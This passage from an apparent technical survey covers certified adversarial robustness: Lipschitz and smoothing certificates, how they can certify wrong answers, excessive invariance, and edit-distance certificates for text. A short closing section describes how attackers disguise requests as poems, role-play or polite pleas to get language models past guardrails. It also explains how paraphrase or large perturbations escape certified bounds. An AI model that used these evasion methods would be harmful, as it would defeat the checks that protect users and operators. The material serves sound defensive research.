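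On CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy has almost disappeared at the usual radii. LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 92.7% is about the same as the ordinary ResNet-18's 93%, although an ordinary network trained on the same generated images might do better. By Zhang and colleagues' equation, the top model in Bunzel's comparison has a natural error of 6.4% and a boundary error of at least 18.3%. Most of its failures are on images it classifies correctly until someone alters them, so giving up more clean accuracy is not the obvious remedy.

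Some loss may still be unavoidable, because a few points of clean accuracy could depend on features so small that any attacker can overwrite them, as the comparison of 91% with 94% suggests. Robustness also has a limit at larger radii. Above an ℓ∞ radius of 0.106, the balls around the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels overlap, so no classifier can be robust on both. This radius is more than three times the usual one, and the limit comes from a single pair among 50,000 images.

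## What a stability guarantee leaves out

Better training would raise accuracy and enlarge certified radii, but a certificate would still guarantee only that a prediction does not change. The prediction may already be wrong, or it may become wrong when an alteration changes what the picture shows. An attacker may also alter the input in a way the certificate does not cover.

### Certified wrong answers

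Brau and colleagues point out that if a network is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong throughout the ball. Certified robust accuracy excludes such cases. For Tobler and colleagues' digit network, it is 0.34 percentage points lower than the share of certified predictions, because 34 of the 10,000 test images were misclassified but had valid certificates.

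The two figures can differ far more. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, imagine a randomised classifier that gives the same class 75% of the vote on every input. With noise of σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula certifies every image at a radius of 0.34. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, 90% of those certificates would apply to wrong predictions.

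Computing certified robust accuracy requires labels, which a deployed system doesn't have, so it can check only whether its current prediction is stable. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) worked out what that check guarantees in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* Suppose the system answers only if the image it receives has a certified radius of at least ε, and otherwise abstains. If an attacker moved the original image by at most ε, the original lies inside the certified ball around the received image, so the classifier gives both the same label. The attack therefore hasn't changed the answer, but that answer may be wrong for both images.

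In a Lipschitz network, moving an image by ε lowers its certified radius by at most ε, so an image with a certified radius of 2ε still has a radius of at least ε after any attack of size ε. LipNeXt, trained with generated images, has a clean accuracy of 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and a certified robust accuracy of 68.6% at 72/255. If it abstained whenever the certified radius was below 36/255, an attack of up to 36/255 could make it abstain more often but could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Under any such attack on the test images, it would answer at least 68.6% correctly and at most 7.3% incorrectly.

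Mangal and colleagues say that an input that passes the check is not an adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input. The two statements differ because Mangal and colleagues assume a limit on how much an attacker can change the input. Suppose the day-and-night classifier, which switches at a brightness of 0.5, answers only when the certified radius is at least 0.1. If an attacker brightens a night photograph from 0.45 to 0.55, the classifier gives no answer, because the certified radius there is only 0.05. If the attacker brightens it to 0.65 instead, the classifier answers "day" with a certified radius of 0.15. That change of 0.2 exceeds the assumed limit of 0.1, but the system cannot detect this because it receives only the altered picture.

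Cullen and colleagues worry that certificates may be "security theater" for users who take "certified" to mean secure. They also warn that certificates help attackers by showing where no adversarial example can be, and they recommend disclosing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This precaution works only against attackers who lack the weights, since anyone who has the weights can compute the certificates.

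### When the picture changes and the prediction does not

Ordinary adversarial examples exploit a network's sensitivity to irrelevant changes in its input. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, described the opposite failure, in which a network doesn't respond to changes that matter to the task. They found that one can alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations.

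*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows with a simple case that a defence can make this failure worse. One way to protect a digit classifier is to round every pixel to black or white before classifying. Changing a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 then has no effect, so the classifier withstands most ℓ∞ attacks. But someone can turn a 1 into a 4 by drawing the missing strokes in a grey just below the rounding threshold. A person sees a 4, but the classifier receives the same rounded image as before.

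In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues extended that study and also tested certified models. They altered images of digits so that people would label them differently, without reference to any particular classifier. For each of 100 test images, a program searched the training images of other classes for the closest match, allowing small rotations, shifts and similar adjustments, then altered the original to resemble it. One version of the attack changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 of 784 on average when it succeeded. The other could change every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, using an editor that enforced the limit.

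Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Made by | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | Program | 55 |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | Program | 21 |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26 |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | Program | 37 |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88 |

The first two figures may be slightly too high, since the text of the 2019 paper gives 48 and 14 for the same attacks. For the few-pixel attack, 34 images kept their old label and people could not agree on another 18, so 48 brings the total to 100.

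One certified network comes with a proof that it labels at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 examples at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof is valid, but "correctly" here means matching the original label anywhere in the ball, and at this radius people often see a different digit.

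On the program's successful examples at 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 16% for a network trained against attacks of up to 0.3. These percentages come from only a few dozen images. But when the team trained a series of networks, agreement with people fell as the size of the changes used in training grew.

A change of 0.4 is large, about 100 of the 255 brightness steps, and at that radius the balls around some MNIST training images of different classes overlap. Yang and colleagues found that no such balls overlap at 0.3, yet people relabelled between 14% and 21% of the program's examples at that radius. An attacker can draw a convincing 5 that is closer to a given 3 than any 5 in the dataset, so the distance between existing images is a poor guide to a safe radius.

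Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem. MNIST contains only centred, straightened digits in nearly pure black and white, so crude features work well on it. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST even after changes of 0.4 per pixel but is presumably a poor guide to eights in general. Training on randomly rotated and shifted digits discourages such shortcuts. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

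### Why no single radius suits every input

Tramèr and colleagues argue that choosing the radius more carefully cannot fully solve this problem. For an input x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true label. A classifier that is stable only up to ε*(x) may still fail on a larger change that preserves the true label. If it is stable beyond ε*(x), it must mislabel the input whose true label has changed. Whenever some label-preserving changes are larger than ε*(x), every radius allows at least one of these errors.

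A change of this size to a photograph can be harmless. Jacobsen and colleagues altered an ImageNet picture of a tennis ball in two ways. One change, with an ℓ2 norm of 23.2, replaced the ball with a strawberry. The other was larger, at 24.3, but almost invisible.

The value of ε*(x) also varies between inputs, and the 2019 study found some pairs of digits easier to turn into each other than others. One could therefore use a different radius for each input, small for a 1 that resembles a 7 and larger for an unmistakable 0. This would avoid many certificates that extend into another class, but it requires estimating the distance to that class. It would not help with the tennis ball, because any radius large enough to include the invisible change also includes the strawberry.

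We could also replace the norm with a distance that matches human judgement, so that any two pictures of the same thing are closer together than pictures of different things. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task, because with the distance and one labelled picture of each class, we could classify any new picture perfectly by finding the nearest labelled one. A second neural network could estimate similarity, but Mangal and colleagues object that an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the certificate unsound.

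For photographs, current radii are mostly too small for this to matter. ImageNet certificates rarely go beyond an ℓ2 radius of 3, far short of the 23.2 that produced the strawberry. The margin is narrower for ℓ∞ changes. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255, about three times the usual radius of 8/255, reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Some defences are already designed for a larger radius of 32/255.

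### The dispute over norm balls

Mangal and colleagues defend research on norm balls, but first they set out two objections to it. The ball includes attacks that few people could carry out, because they require control over every value in the input. It also leaves out many attacks, because real attackers need not keep their changes small. Researchers have fooled face recognition systems with specially made eyeglasses, and have used stickers to make a classifier read stop signs as speed limit signs. A sticker that covers 1% of an ImageNet picture and changes each value there by half the brightness range has an ℓ2 length of about 19, over six times a certified radius of 3. Cullen and colleagues add that ℓp certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts of the whole picture.

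Mangal and colleagues reply that stability under tiny changes is a minimum requirement. They consider a classifier unsound if meaningless noise changes its answer, even if nobody attacks it, because it must be relying on something other than the features people use. This is a good reason to reject an unstable classifier but a weaker reason to trust a stable one, since an attacker can use a sticker that changes the image by more than the guarantee covers.

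They also argue that a proof needs an exact set of allowed changes, and nobody can define general similarity of meaning exactly. A norm ball is exact, and the methods developed for it extend to some other changes. For rotations, one can limit the angle instead of the pixel values and certify every angle within that limit. The same approach works for any change described by a few parameters, but not for changes nobody has thought to describe.

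Training for robustness is also said to improve performance on unfamiliar data and make transfer to new tasks easier. These benefits are reasons to train for robustness, but a network could have them without any certificate of stability.

The two sides disagree more about one assumption than about the mathematics. Mangal and colleagues treat certified robust accuracy as a guarantee of correct answers under attack, which requires assuming that the true label stays the same throughout the ball around every natural input. They call this assumption mild, and it seems safe for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, but the labels that Tramèr and colleagues collected contradict it for MNIST at 0.4.

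Mangal and colleagues conceded in 2023 that certified defences were not widely used and that the practical effect of the research was unclear. Two years later, Cullen and colleagues still saw no support in the literature for using certificates in practice and urged researchers to start from particular applications.

### Counting edits in text

For text, it is unclear even what counts as a small change. Letters and words are discrete, and two texts may differ in length, so the norms used for images do not apply directly. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) recommends starting from the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another.

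In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained the first text classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 under edit distance. If each edit changes the margin M by at most G, the prediction cannot change within M/G edits, rounded down. With G = 1 and a margin of 2.7, no change of up to two edits can alter the prediction.

As with images, they bound each layer's Lipschitz constant and multiply the bounds. Inside the network, a text is a sequence of vectors, one for each position, and an inserted character makes the sequence longer. They therefore use a distance that works for sequences of different lengths. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm to the distance, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them. Each layer's constant under this distance follows from its weights, and dividing the layer's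 output by that constant keeps the whole network's constant at 1 or below.

The table gives accuracies in percent for one of the three versions they trained on each dataset.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 69.7 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 74.6 | 31.4 | 5.9 |
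| Fake-News (articles) | 95.9 | 88.9 | 76.0 |

On Fake-News, 4.3% of texts were still certified at ten edits. On the other datasets, the certified radii are very small, partly because the bound is loose. The researchers tried every possible single edit on AG-News, up to about 86,000 for one text, and found that 62.1% of predictions were both correct and stable, while their method had certified only 38.8%. The method took about a hundredth of a second per text, whereas the exhaustive test took 29 seconds and became impractical at two edits.

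On SST-2, the smoothness constraint also lowered accuracy from about 87% to 67% for networks of the same design. Always giving the more common answer scores 56%.

The method covers only convolutional networks, but most current language models are transformers. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and transformers usually rely on a tokenizer, which groups characters into chunks before the network processes them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list the Lipschitz constant of a tokenizer as an open problem.

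Smoothing avoids both obstacles. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) makes thousands of shortened copies of a text by deleting most of its words at random, classifies each copy with a transformer and takes the majority vote. If it deletes 90% of the words, each replaced word appears in a tenth of the copies. With six replaced words, 53% of the copies contain none of them, so the replacements cannot flip a unanimous vote. With seven, that share falls to 48%, and the guarantee no longer holds.

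The method therefore cannot certify a radius of more than six words at this deletion rate. The median radius reached that limit for spam and unreliable news, but was two words for AG-News and IMDB. Clean accuracy on these four datasets was between 88% and 98%, though each certificate holds with only 95% confidence. *CluCERT* (2025), a more recent method for large language models, counts only replaced words, and Huang and colleagues note that inserting a single word invalidates certificates of that kind.

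Edit distance matches meaning even less well than pixel distance matches appearance. Replacing one letter turns "the drug is now safe" into "the drug is not safe", so even a radius of one character can include a reversal of meaning. Conversely, "The film bored me" and "I found the movie dull" mean much the same but are five word edits apart, well beyond the median radius for film reviews. An attacker can therefore leave the certified ball by paraphrasing the text.

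Attackers reword requests to get language models to answer them despite guardrails, the filters and rules around a model that should block such requests. They may disguise a request as a poem, a role-play or a very polite plea.

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev, presenting it as showing that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that every checker leaves some truth about forbidden prompts unproved. Vassilev first assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power, then limits the length. The unproved truth concerns how long a program must be to output a given prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, so the theorem by itself does not show that a forbidden prompt gets through or give attackers a way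 to find one.

### Stability as one part of a system

Other parts of a system can handle some of what a certificate leaves out. Mangal and colleagues suggest rejecting inputs that fail the stability check or passing them to a person. This creates work even when nobody attacks the system. With the LipNeXt model trained on generated images and a radius of 36/255, a person would have to review 11 of every 100 CIFAR-10 images because the network could not certify a correct answer.

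Mangal and colleagues also cite safety analyses of camera-guided machines in which a more accurate image classifier led to stronger formal guarantees for the whole machine. Networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate where their predictions are stable, so a vehicle could rely on its camera when a stability check passes and slow down when it fails. This link between stability and accuracy has been observed but not proved, and an attacker who exceeds the certified radius can break it.

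For language models, Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Certificates could narrow that search, because testers could skip typing errors within a certified radius and try rewording instead.
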